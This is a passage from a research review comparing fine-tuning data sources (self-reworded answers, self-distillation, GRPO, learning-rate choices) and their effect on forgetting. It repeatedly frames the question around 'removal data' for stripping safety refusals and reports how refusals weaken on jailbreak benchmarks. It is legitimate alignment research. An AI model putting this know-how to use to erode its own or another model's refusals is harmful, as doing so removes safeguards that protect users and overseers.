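The safety columns of the table follow the same pattern. None of the seven datasets was meant to weaken refusals, but after training on Dolly's original answers, the model responded safely to only 26.5% of harmful requests under attack. With rewordings, the figure was about 70%. Rewordings protected safety less for arithmetic, where the win rate held but the share of safe responses under attack still fell from 88.9% to 65.6%.

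Yang's group counted a response as safe if it contained certain keywords, which could favour the rewordings. A model that has picked up a new style may refuse a request in words that aren't on the list, and its refusal would then be counted as unsafe.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used a stronger measure in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They sent each model the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, then used a second model, fine-tuned on human judgments, to classify whether each response gave substantial help. The harmfulness score is the fraction of requests that the tested model fulfilled.

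The researchers wanted to know whether refusals weaken because of the content of the training data or because of fine-tuning itself. They took 14,624 questions unrelated to safety from each of two datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, and had Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, answer them all. Unlike Yang's group, they didn't show the model the original answers. For each dataset, they trained five copies of the model on its own answers and compared them with five copies trained on the original answers. The copies within each group differed only in their random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.

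With both sets of questions, the copies trained on the model's own answers had much lower harmfulness scores than those trained on the original answers. They were slightly safer than the starting model after one pass through the Dolly questions and slightly less safe after five. Fraser and colleagues conclude that refusals weaken because the content or format of the data is new to the model, and that the fine-tuning process does little harm by itself. Only the original Dolly answers were written by people, although Fraser and colleagues describe both sets that way, so the Alpaca half of the experiment compares the model's own answers with another model's.

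Results varied by chance when the runs were repeated. After four passes through Dolly's original answers, the five copies of Llama had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. Yang's group gives only one figure for each condition, so chance could explain a gap of a few points in its results, but probably not a gap of 40.

Fraser's group also worked with Mistral-7B but ran the own-answers experiment only on Llama-3.2-1B. The paper describes its models as instruction-tuned but links to base models, so it is uncertain which version the group used. If it used the base model, the result has a different explanation. A base model often fails to answer any request properly, harmful or not. Training on Dolly or Alpaca would teach it to answer questions, which would raise its harmfulness score without removing any refusals, and training on its own answers would teach it far less. Yang's results are firmer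 evidence that familiar text protects refusals, because Llama-2-7b-chat was known to have safety training.

Familiar text therefore tends to preserve all of a model's behaviour, including its refusals, rather than selectively protecting fluency and reasoning. This is what the theory would suggest, since the expected first update from a model's own unaltered samples is zero. Self-written answers are thus not a gentler way to make every change a trainer might want. Removal data has to contain answers where the model would normally refuse, which it rarely writes, and that part is unfamiliar whoever the author is. None of these experiments measured how much the style of the remaining text matters once the refusal is gone.

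A model may keep its abilities after fine-tuning because the training barely changed it, in which case it will also still refuse many of the requests it refused before. To show that one source of removal data does less damage than another, researchers would therefore have to compare models that refuse equally rarely.

### Adding the model's own text to someone else's

Later methods used the model's own answers more selectively. *Selective Self-Rehearsal* (2024) observes that if a model already answers a question correctly, training it on a different correct answer changes it for no benefit. The method therefore trains on the model's own answer when it is correct and on the reference answer only when it is wrong. In a test, the model learned to recognise unanswerable questions without getting worse at general knowledge or arithmetic. Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Self-to-Supervised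 Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*, extended this approach to mathematics, Python programming and reading comprehension, using the reference answer or a paraphrase of it when the model's answer was wrong. They report higher scores than ordinary SFT on the training tasks and better generalisation to other tasks.

In *Talking to Yourself*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the task answers unchanged and varied the data mixed in with them. The task data consisted of 10,000 examples from five language tasks, including translation and summarisation. Before training, each model generated another 10,000 questions and answered them, and the researchers added these dialogues to the task data. For comparison, they instead added the same number of examples from Alpaca or from UltraChat, a public collection of chat dialogues.

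The experiments covered five chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, five general benchmarks and two ways of training. Adding self-written dialogues to the task data gave the best score in 40 of the 50 comparisons. On the main tasks, scores with the dialogues were usually as high as with the task data alone, or slightly higher.

The paper's most informative experiments use the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and change who wrote the extra dialogues. Before training, this model solved 75.8% of GSM8K problems.

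| Source of the added text | GSM8K accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself | 74.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 72.8 |
| UltraChat | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 65.7 |
| No added text | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 56.8 |
| Alpaca | 55.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 50.3 |

Adding text from Qwen2.5-7B left the model worse at arithmetic than adding no text, although Qwen was better at arithmetic than the model being trained. This is hard to explain if only the quality of the author matters. The model scored only 1.4 points higher with its own text than with text from its 70-billion-parameter relative, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of this size. These two models come from the same developer and generation, so their styles may be very similar.

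Each model invented its own questions, so this experiment doesn't hold them constant. The comparison with the Llama 2 models is even weaker. The researchers had to use a different method to get dialogues from those models, and prompted them for questions about everyday life. Some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table could therefore come from a narrower range of topics.

Sun's group ruled out that the dialogues protect arithmetic because some of them contain arithmetic. They used GPT-4o to classify 2,000 of the dialogues by subject, and about 5% of Llama 3's and 11% of Qwen's involved mathematics, logic or programming. When they removed all such dialogues and trained the models again, Llama 3 scored 73.7% on GSM8K instead of 74.2%, and Qwen scored 82.3% instead of 82.1%. In another run, they mixed in GSM8K's own training problems with their original solutions. GSM8K accuracy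 dropped sharply, then climbed slowly, and hadn't fully recovered by the end of training. Training on ordinary conversation in the model's own style seems to have protected its arithmetic better than training on arithmetic solutions written in a different style.

Sun and colleagues overstate the trained models' quality when they call them comparable to the originals. Training all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat on the task data alone cut its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 44.6% to 0.7%. Adding self-written dialogues brought it back only to 25.1%, slightly below the 26.8% with UltraChat.

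### Length, format and correctness

An answer in the model's own words is usually more familiar to the model than the original, but it usually differs in other ways too. It may be longer, have a different layout or correct a mistake, and any of these could explain why training on it does less damage.

Answer length is a particular problem for the AlpacaEval results. A model trained on one-sentence answers will probably start giving them, and *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) warns that judges such as GPT-4 may prefer longer answers. Some of the fall from 66.0% to 27.6% after training on Alpaca may therefore reflect shorter answers rather than lost ability. The length problem is even clearer with OpenFunctions, where the original answers are bare lines of code and, in the published example, Llama 2's rewording adds a paragraph of explanation.

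But length can't account for the whole effect. LIMA's answers are on average more than twice as long as the thousand longest in Alpaca, and Llama 2's score still fell by about 25 points after training on them. The gap between original and reworded answers was 18 points for LIMA, 37 for Alpaca and 40 for Dolly, which is roughly what one would expect if length explained part of the effect. This is only a rough indication, because the datasets differ in other ways too. Length also can't explain the arithmetic drop with OpenFunctions, because a script checks those answers and their length doesn't affect the score.

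Ren and colleagues tested length more directly by varying how much detail GPT-4 put into the training answers. They trained Llama 2 13B on explanations of the answers to commonsense questions, then tested it on GSM8K, where it had scored 35.0% before this training. Training on human explanations lowered the score to 13.2%, while training on GPT-4's own explanations raised it to 37.9%. They also had GPT-4 expand the human explanations into detailed steps. The expanded versions were almost twice as long as GPT-4's own, at 323 tokens against 177, yet the model trained on them scored only 13.5%.

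Mistral 7B, by contrast, started at 41.3% and fell to 25.8% after training on the human explanations, but rose to 46.2% after GPT-4's and to 48.7% after the expanded human ones. The extra detail reversed all of the loss in Mistral 7B but none of it in the other model, so length and layout may matter a good deal for some models.

Correctness is harder to hold constant. Yang's group could check rewordings automatically only where there was a final answer to compare, and even then the reasoning might be wrong. Wu and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B, a very small model from Google, reword human solutions to competition mathematics problems. They discarded rewordings with a wrong final answer but didn't check the steps in between. Training on the rest lowered the model's accuracy on the same kind of problem by 29% of its starting value, while training on its own filtered solutions raised accuracy by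 9%. The rewordings were in the model's own words, but they may have contained reasoning that such a small model couldn't follow or had garbled.

### Keeping the original text

A better control keeps the outside author's answers and changes only how the model learns from them, so length, format and correctness stay the same. Wu's group did this by leaving the least predictable tokens out of the loss. The whole human solution stayed in the model's input, but tokens with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning a probability below 0.4, gave no training signal. This excluded between 20% and 24% of the tokens.

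The table gives the average change in accuracy on tasks other than the one used for training, as a percentage of the starting accuracy. These tasks include arithmetic, science questions and database queries.

| Model and training task | Human solutions | Human solutions without unlikely tokens | Model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Python | −34.7 | −0.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | −14.1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
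| Gemma 2 2B, Python | −38.2 | +0.4 | −8.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | −36.7 | −2.9 | −1.7 |

Leaving out the unlikely tokens prevented nearly all of the forgetting, about as much as training on the model's own solutions did. This is strong evidence that unlikely tokens cause much of the damage, because the text was otherwise identical. It also suggests that self-generated answers help only because they contain few such tokens.

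Less learning doesn't explain why the models forgot less when the loss left out the unlikely tokens, even though this removed most of the training signal. Llama 3's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 6% of its starting value when the loss left out those tokens, and fell by 18% when it included them. The fall is a more serious concern, because it makes training on the full human solutions a weak baseline. Something went wrong if training made the model worse at the task it was being trained on, and a more careful run might also have caused less forgetting.

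*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) also kept the original text but got a much smaller effect. Ordinary SFT treats the next token in the reference answer as the only right one. This method uses a second copy of the model as a teacher, which is given the reference answer in its prompt and produces a probability for every possible next token. Where the reference has "mass", for instance, the teacher may also give some probability to "weight". The model being trained gets only the question and the answer so far, and learns to match all the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's weights slowly follow that model's weights.

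Zhu and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to call software tools correctly. The new method outperformed SFT on this task by 1 to 8 percentage points. SFT lowered the average score on five general benchmarks by 2 to 5 points, and the new method recovered less than one point of that in every model. When the group trained three of the models on facts from recent news, the new method's average was up to 1.4 points higher than SFT's in two models and slightly lower in the third. Zhu and colleagues call the gains in retention modest.

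Their measurements suggest a reason. At places in the tool-use answers where even the teacher gave the reference token a probability well below 1, the model gave that token an average probability of 0.10 before training. SFT raised it to 0.94 and the new method to 0.86, so both methods made the model adopt the outside author's choice almost completely. The five tokens the model originally ranked highest at those places held 88% of the probability before training, 5% after SFT and 10% after the new method. Wu's group, by contrast, never trained its models on such tokens. The benchmarks may also hide some of the benefit, because four of the five are multiple-choice tests of the kind on which scores barely changed in Yang's experiments.

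Zhu's group also tried a method in which the model trains on answers it writes during training. On the news task, this method kept the general scores highest, partly because the models learned so little from the news. They answered only 6% to 10% of questions about it correctly, compared with 36% to 48% after SFT.

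## Experiments on how closely the data must follow the model

A model's own answers go out of date as training changes the model. In most of the experiments on rewording and self-written dialogue, the model wrote its answers once, before training. Other studies have tested whether one set of answers is enough or the model has to keep writing new ones as it learns. These studies all used harmless tasks, so applying their results to removal data is again an inference.

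### Answers from the starting model

Chen and colleagues, who built the simulation with two Gaussian peaks, also ran the broadest comparison on real language models. They used Llama 3 chat models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each model learned one of three tasks: IFEval, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) or Countdown, in which the model combines a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Each task had 10,000 to 13,000 training questions, and the researchers could check every answer automatically.

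The training answers came from three sources. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, wrote the first set. The starting model wrote the second before training, attempting each question five times. The researchers kept only the correct answers from these two sets and used them for ordinary SFT. For the third, the model wrote its answers throughout training with a form of RL called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

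Chen's group measured forgetting as the average loss of accuracy on five tests outside the training task: the other two tasks, competition mathematics, and two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The average therefore mixes lost ability with weakened refusals. The table gives the loss in percentage points for the two smaller models, and a negative number means the scores improved.

| Model and training task | Larger model's answers (SFT) | Starting model's answers (SFT) | Answers written during training (GRPO) |
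|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

The starting model's answers did less damage than the larger model's in three of the six comparisons and more in the other three. The average loss was 17 points with the starting model's answers, 21 with the larger model's, and less than 1 with GRPO. Training a model on text in its own words is therefore not enough to keep the loss as small as it is with GRPO.

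This is also a puzzle for the theory. Correct answers sampled from the starting model form the closest target that always succeeds, so training on them should move the model very little. But a real training run can end up somewhere other than its target. After training on its own IFEval answers, Llama 1B had a KL divergence from its starting point of 52.4, compared with 2.6 after GRPO. Chen's group reports that GRPO reached similar accuracy on the new tasks, so most of that movement can't have been necessary for success. Repeated passes over the same few answers may account for some of it, as may the filter, which removes every question that the model never got right.

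The larger models also lost more from SFT on another model's answers than from GRPO. Llama 8B lost 27.8, 38.5 and 36.4 points after SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers to IFEval, MMLU and Countdown respectively, and at most 3.4 points after GRPO. Qwen 7B lost between 5.6 and 29.2 points after SFT and at most 0.2 after GRPO.

SFT also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. Before training, Llama 8B won 41.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, this time against GPT-4. SFT on IFEval reduced that to 23.5%, on MMLU to 11.6%, and on Countdown to zero, while GRPO left it between 41% and 43%. The format of the Countdown answers probably explains the zero. Joshi, Srebro and Malach point out in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) that the released answers contain no reasoning, and a model trained on thousands of bare equations may well start to answer everything just as briefly.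 The Countdown losses could therefore be due as much to the format of the answers as to their source.

### Answers written along the way

GRPO differs from SFT in more than the source of its answers, so Chen's group tried to find out which difference protects the model from forgetting. Models trained with GRPO forgot similarly little with or without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

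GRPO also pushes down answers that are worse than average, which SFT never does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this penalty reduces forgetting by training a model on chemistry questions in four ways. One method sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones, which amounts to SFT with constantly renewed data. It gave roughly the same balance of learning and forgetting as GRPO. Another method, SimPO, learned from both right and wrong answers, but other models had written them all in advance. Its results resembled those of ordinary SFT. The protection against forgetting therefore seems to come from training on the model's current answers, with the penalty on bad ones adding little.

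Chen and colleagues then tested how recent the answers need to be. They had the two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the IFEval or MMLU questions, then trained the models on these answers with SFT. They repeated this until the models scored as well on the task as they had after training on the larger model's answers. The models forgot little or nothing. This shows that a model doesn't need to write new answers at every training step, and that SFT can preserve old abilities about as well as RL can.

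The paper's comparison of renewed answers with fixed sets doesn't quite prove that the answers have to come from the current model, because renewing them also gives the model more variety and less repetition. The paper doesn't include a run with new answers from the starting model in every round, which would have separated the two explanations.

In another experiment, Chen's group saved the answers that a model wrote during GRPO and used them for SFT. The resulting model learned slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more, but it did far better than models trained on other fixed answers. In the digit experiment in *RL's Razor*, SFT on labels from an RL-trained network had matched RL completely. The saved answers are strictly off-policy, since an earlier run produced them. It is unclear why they should be safer than the starting model's own answers, and Chen's group says that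 the benefit is still unexplained.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDFT, a method that uses answers from another source while training the model on its own current answers. Zhu's group later adapted it. The teacher is again a copy of the model with a correct answer in its prompt. The model being trained (the student) writes its own answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of that answer, rather than of the reference answer.

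On a task that required the right call to a software tool, the model solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them when given a correct answer. The model given the answer, which served as the teacher, remained fairly close to the starting model. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT on the reference answers.

The researchers also had the teacher write a fixed set of answers and trained the student on those, which is close to the rewording method that Yang's group tested in 2024. Training on these answers worked better than SFT on the original answers but not as well as SDFT, which used the same teacher. The paper reports this as a gap in performance, so it is better evidence about how well the model learned than about how much it forgot.

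### Comparing models that learned equally well

A model that learns less usually forgets less, which makes many of these comparisons hard to interpret. Chen's group, for example, tested REINFORCE, a simpler RL method, on Llama 8B. It caused almost no forgetting on Countdown, but it raised the model's score on the task by only 7.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 60.4.

*RL's Razor* addresses this problem by comparing models at the same level of success. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool calls. For SFT, they took the mathematics answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o, and kept one correct answer to each question. They trained dozens of models with different settings and kept only those with close to the best combinations of scores on the new task and on old abilities. They then fitted a curve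 through these models to show how much old ability each method loses at a given accuracy on the new task.

As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on six general benchmarks stayed nearly flat with RL but fell with SFT. The contrast was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some of the old ability at moderate accuracy, but that ability dropped quickly as accuracy approached its maximum. When the group repeated the chemistry SFT runs on larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the models started from higher general scores but lost just as much in reaching high accuracy.

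The group also tested whether the losses came only from differences in answer format. They ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the models and measured whether paragraphs with similar internal representations in the original model still had similar ones after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, an RL-trained model scored 0.94 and an SFT-trained model of similar accuracy scored 0.56. SFT had changed how the model represents unrelated text, which a difference in answer format would not explain.

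These curves are strong evidence that RL preserved more than SFT did in these models. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the source of the answers, because the answers and the training method changed together. Only the chemistry run that trained on the model's own correct answers separated these two factors.

### Does distance explain the loss?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting in language models was fairly closely related to KL divergence from the starting model (R² = 0.71). Chen and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in language models (R² of about 0.27, calculated from a correlation of 0.52).

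Part of this disagreement probably arises because Chen's group pooled results across tasks. The correlation covers 18 runs on three tasks, and the scale of KL differs greatly between them. Under GRPO, Llama 1B moved by 70.6 in KL on Countdown and lost nothing. Qwen 1.5B moved by only 3.0 when it trained on its own MMLU answers, and lost 14 points. The correlation within each task, calculated from the paper's published values, is about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

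Six runs per task are very few, however, and the high correlations mostly reflect the contrast between GRPO, which moved the models very little and caused little forgetting, and both kinds of SFT, which moved them further and caused more. KL poorly predicts which of the two SFT sources causes more forgetting. The source that moved a model further also caused more forgetting in only two of the six comparisons. On MMLU, training on their own answers moved both models less than training on the larger model's answers, yet caused more forgetting. KL may therefore explain why RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but not why one source's answers cause more forgetting than another's.

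### The learning rate

A simpler explanation for much of the forgetting is that the SFT learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, was too high. Chen and colleagues found that reducing it to a tenth of the usual value made training on the starting model's answers less harmful. But the models then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. They concluded that SFT involves a tradeoff between learning the new task and retaining existing abilities.

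Joshi and colleagues argue that this trade-off is much milder than it looks. They took Chen's released training data and changed only the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples in each update. Smaller batches mean more updates in each pass through the data, so a model can still learn the task when each update is smaller. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on the five other tests, both in percentage points.

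| Model and training task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The two SFT columns use the same questions and answers, so the source of the answers can't explain any of the difference between the columns. Gentler settings reduced the average loss from 26 points to 2. In Chen's smaller models, replacing the larger model's answers with the starting model's reduced the average loss only from 21 to 17. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different models and tasks, but it suggests that the learning rate mattered more than which model wrote the answers.

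It is unclear which learning rate Chen's group used for Llama 8B. Joshi's group took its higher rate from Chen's published training script, which gives ten times the rate printed in Chen's paper. The script is probably right, because Joshi's gentler MMLU run used twice the printed rate and lost nothing. A run at the printed rate is therefore unlikely to have lost the 38.5 points that Chen's group reported.

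The comparison also favours SFT somewhat, because Joshi's group looked for better SFT settings but ran GRPO with a single configuration. Even so, GRPO caused less forgetting in both experiments with the 1-billion-parameter model.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen 7B on the tool-use task from the SDFT paper. One SFT run scored 67.4% on the new task but reduced the average on six general benchmarks from 65.0% to 54.3%. A gentler run scored 66.3% and kept the average at 63.5%. The harsher run's advantage on the new task was about one of the test's 97 questions. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues chose their models by the new task alone, a method that would have picked the harsher run here.

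In that paper's most striking experiment, one model learned three skills in succession. It lost each skill as it learned the next when trained with SFT, but kept all three with SDFT. Joshi's group repeated the first two stages, chemistry followed by tool use, and found the same difference. When they then used gentler settings for SFT in the second stage only, the model kept its chemistry and general scores essentially as well as with SDFT.

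The objection is weaker against *RL's Razor*, which had already tried many settings and kept the best combinations. Its range for the 3-billion-parameter model included the learning rate and batch size that Joshi's group later chose for chemistry. Yet the two groups reached opposite conclusions about the same chemistry dataset. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, SFT raised Qwen 7B's chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered its score on a broader set of general tests by only 1.4 points. They also report difficulty reproducing the amount of forgetting in the SDFT paper, which uses the same dataset, and say they don't know why.

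Other work supports part of Joshi's case. The group credits an earlier study by Lin and colleagues with showing that smaller learning rates can reduce the harm to general abilities with little loss of performance on the new task. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also found that lower rates preserved more of a model's general ability, but SFT always lowered the score on its six general tests to some extent. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), lower rates also take more computing because they require many more updates, although mixing in replay data, which represent what the model already knows, allows a high rate without much forgetting. Recent work still reports severe losses, such as the average drop of 33.2 points in general scores after SFT in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

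The learning rate is therefore a serious confounder for any study that compares two sources of removal data at a single setting. If the model trained on one source turned out worse, the cause might be who wrote the answers, or the learning rate might have been too high for that dataset. The same problem affects the 2024 rewording experiments, where a lower rate might have narrowed the gap between the original and reworded answers.

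### Where current answers still help

Gentle SFT worked better on some tasks than on others. Joshi's group also trained Qwen 7B on multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam. When they allowed an average loss of at most 3 points on older abilities, SFT improved the exam score by 7.3 points and SDFT by 18.5. When they instead chose the settings with the best combined result, SFT gained 23.3 points on the exam and lost 9.9 on older abilities, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Competition mathematics scores fell by about 19 points after SFT and 2 after SDFT, and instruction-following scores fell by about 23 points with both.

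SDFT was also less sensitive to the learning rate. Both methods caused severe forgetting at high rates, but SDFT usually degraded more slowly. The main practical benefit of training on current answers may be that a poor choice of settings does less damage.

SDFT had no consistent advantage over SFT for refusals. Qwen 7B scored 77.2% on WildGuardTest before training. After training on chemistry, it scored 75.1% with SFT and 73.0% with SDFT. After training on the bar exam, it scored 65.2% with SFT and 70.9% with SDFT.

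In Joshi's experiments, as in Dombrowski's tests of safety removal, scores fell most on tests in which the model has to write something. At the highest learning rate, these scores fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed options fell by 3 to 8.

Training on short answers can weaken a model's reasoning. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical questions whose reference answers contained no reasoning. SFT shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy on the medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. The student in SDFT learned from its own long answers, so training pushed it less toward the short style of the references.

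SDFT depends on how well the model can use the example in its prompt. In chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 at 14 billion. Zhu and colleagues tested SDFT on four models, and each learned less with it than with SFT, averaged over tool use and three science subjects. After SDFT on tool use, Llama 8B's average general score was unchanged, but its accuracy on the task fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. Qwen3-8B-Base learned the task slightly better with SDFT than with SFT but forgot more, and its score for following instructions fell from 40.8% to 17.1%. Zhu's group used the same learning rate for all methods within each setting, which may have put SDFT at a disadvantage.

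Zhu and colleagues suggest that a student with little knowledge of a subject writes poor answers, and that the probabilities a teacher assigns to the tokens of a wrong answer are of little use. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found a related limit in SDFT. It works poorly when the desired behaviour requires a fundamental change in how the model writes, so they had difficulty using it to teach a model to reason step by step if it did not already do so.

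## Separating poor answers from unfamiliar ones

In most of these experiments, the outside answers came from people or stronger models and were usually good. A weaker model's answers are likely to be both worse than the target model's own and unlike them. A model trained on an expert's answers should keep its abilities if errors cause the damage, but will lose some ability if unfamiliarity does. All the relevant experiments used harmless tasks, so applying their results to safety-removal data is again an inference.

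### What would decide the question

Deciding between these explanations would take two comparisons. The first uses two sets of answers to the same questions that are equally probable under the target, but one set contains more errors, so any difference between the resulting models comes from quality. The second uses two sets that are equally correct and complete, but one is more probable under the target, so any difference comes from familiarity. In both comparisons, the answers would also have to match in length and layout, and each dataset would need its own well-chosen learning rate. The researchers would also have to test skills that the training data doesn't cover, because a model can learn a new task badly without forgetting anything.

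In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) came closest to running the full experiment. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small base model, on solutions to competition mathematics problems and tested it on 500 other problems. People wrote one set of solutions, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the rest. For some sets, the researchers asked the larger model for thoroughly flawed solutions and mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer. The flawed solutions contained invented formulas and false lemmas.

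| Training solutions | Loss at the start of training | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.86 | 17 |
| Larger model, right final answer | 0.57 | 23 |
| Larger model, wrong final answer | 0.58 | 19 |
| 25% thoroughly flawed | 0.55 | 18 |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 0.59 | 14 |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 0.58 | 12 |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 0.59 | 8 |

The larger model's solutions were all about equally probable under the target model, yet accuracy fell steadily as the share of flawed solutions rose. When trained only on flawed solutions, the target model scored below its 12% from before training. This is good evidence that quality matters separately from familiarity, although average loss is a rough control for familiarity. A false lemma may contain one very improbable token in otherwise predictable text, which would hardly change the average.

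The other half of the experiment provides weaker evidence. The larger model reworded the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no details. Training on these rewordings raised accuracy from 17% to 20% in the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 37% in a 9-billion-parameter one. But the rewording lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, or by about 0.03 nats per token. Such a small change in familiarity probably did not produce the whole gain, and the rewordings may have helped because they were clearer. The smaller model also solved only 15 more problems, and the paper reports the highest score from each run.

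### When a wrong answer is a good example

Chandra's group also found that training on solutions with wrong final answers could improve a model more than training on correct human solutions. On grade-school arithmetic, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% on the larger model's solutions with correct final answers, and 40% on those with wrong ones. The group concludes that closeness to the model's own distribution can matter at least as much as correctness.

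However, the final answer is a poor guide to the quality of a solution. The researchers read ten of the larger model's solutions with wrong answers and ten with right ones. They found only minor problems in six of the first group and fundamental flaws in four of the second. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The model split the problem into overlapping cases, counted some choices twice and missed others, but still got the correct answer, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

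Correctness mattered much more on Countdown, which requires an exact sequence of operations. The same small model scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on incorrect ones. The gaps for two other models were 16 and 17 points.

These experiments measured how well base models learned a task, not what chat models forgot. They show that training on poor answers can make a model reason poorly, but not how much it would harm the model's performance on other subjects.

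### A smaller model's text

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested text from a smaller model and concluded that it worked less well because of its source, not its quality. They used preference training, which gives a model two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual chat model, wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts in seven languages. A separate model scored the answers, and the researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with a clearly worse one. They then repeated the process with answers from aya-3B, which is a third the size of EuroLLM.

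EuroLLM's average score in a language rose by at most 1.7 points with aya-3B's text, compared with 3.6 points with its own. The researchers also tried SFT on the best answers alone. The table gives the change in points, averaged over the seven languages from the paper's results.

| Training method | EuroLLM-9B, own text | EuroLLM-9B, aya-3B's text | aya-3B, own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, one language at a time | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
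| Preference pairs, all languages together | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| SFT on best answers, one language at a time | −0.8 | −4.7 | −6.1 |
| SFT on best answers, all languages together | 0.0 | −6.8 | −7.4 |

EuroLLM's own text had a small, inconsistent advantage over aya-3B's in preference training. When the researchers trained on one language at a time, all of the average advantage came from Italian, for which they had only three tests. Across the other six languages, the two sources did equally well. When they trained on all the languages together, EuroLLM's own text was slightly better on average but worse in Italian.

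The gap is much larger under SFT, the more relevant method for removal data. But the source of the answers can't fully explain it. SFT on aya-3B's best answers harmed aya-3B itself at least as much as it harmed EuroLLM. A small model may be more fragile, and the SFT runs used a learning rate forty times that of preference training. Even so, something about these answers seems to have harmed whichever model trained on them.

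aya-3B's answers were probably worse, since the scoring model gave them lower average scores in every language. They were also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, while EuroLLM's were sampled at 0.7. At 0.1, a model nearly always picks the most probable token, so the 64 answers to a prompt will be very similar. The best may be only slightly better than the worst, which leaves less for preference training to learn from. The low temperature also makes the text differ from what aya-3B would write at an ordinary temperature.

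The researchers argue that the effect appears whichever model supplies the outside text, but they tested only one direction. They could also have trained aya-3B on EuroLLM's higher-scoring answers. If aya-3B had still done worse than with its own text, lower quality could not have been the reason. The source of the answers may well matter, but the experiment doesn't rule out that quality matters too.

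### Choosing answers by their probability

A cleaner way to vary familiarity is to collect several correct answers to each question and choose among them by their probability under the target model. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) did this in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, using about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming and logic. They generated answers with six models and removed the answers that failed a correctness check. They then trained each base model on the answers to which it assigned the highest probability, and compared this with training on the answers from the strongest of the six models, Llama 3.1 405B.

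Mistral 7B averaged 36.3% across nine mathematics and programming scores when trained on the most probable answers, and 32.7% when trained on answers from the 405-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5% and 38.8%, respectively. The largest advantage for any model was 13.8 points. More data didn't make up for a poor fit, as Llama 3.1 8B scored only 31.7% after training on three times as many correct answers chosen at random.

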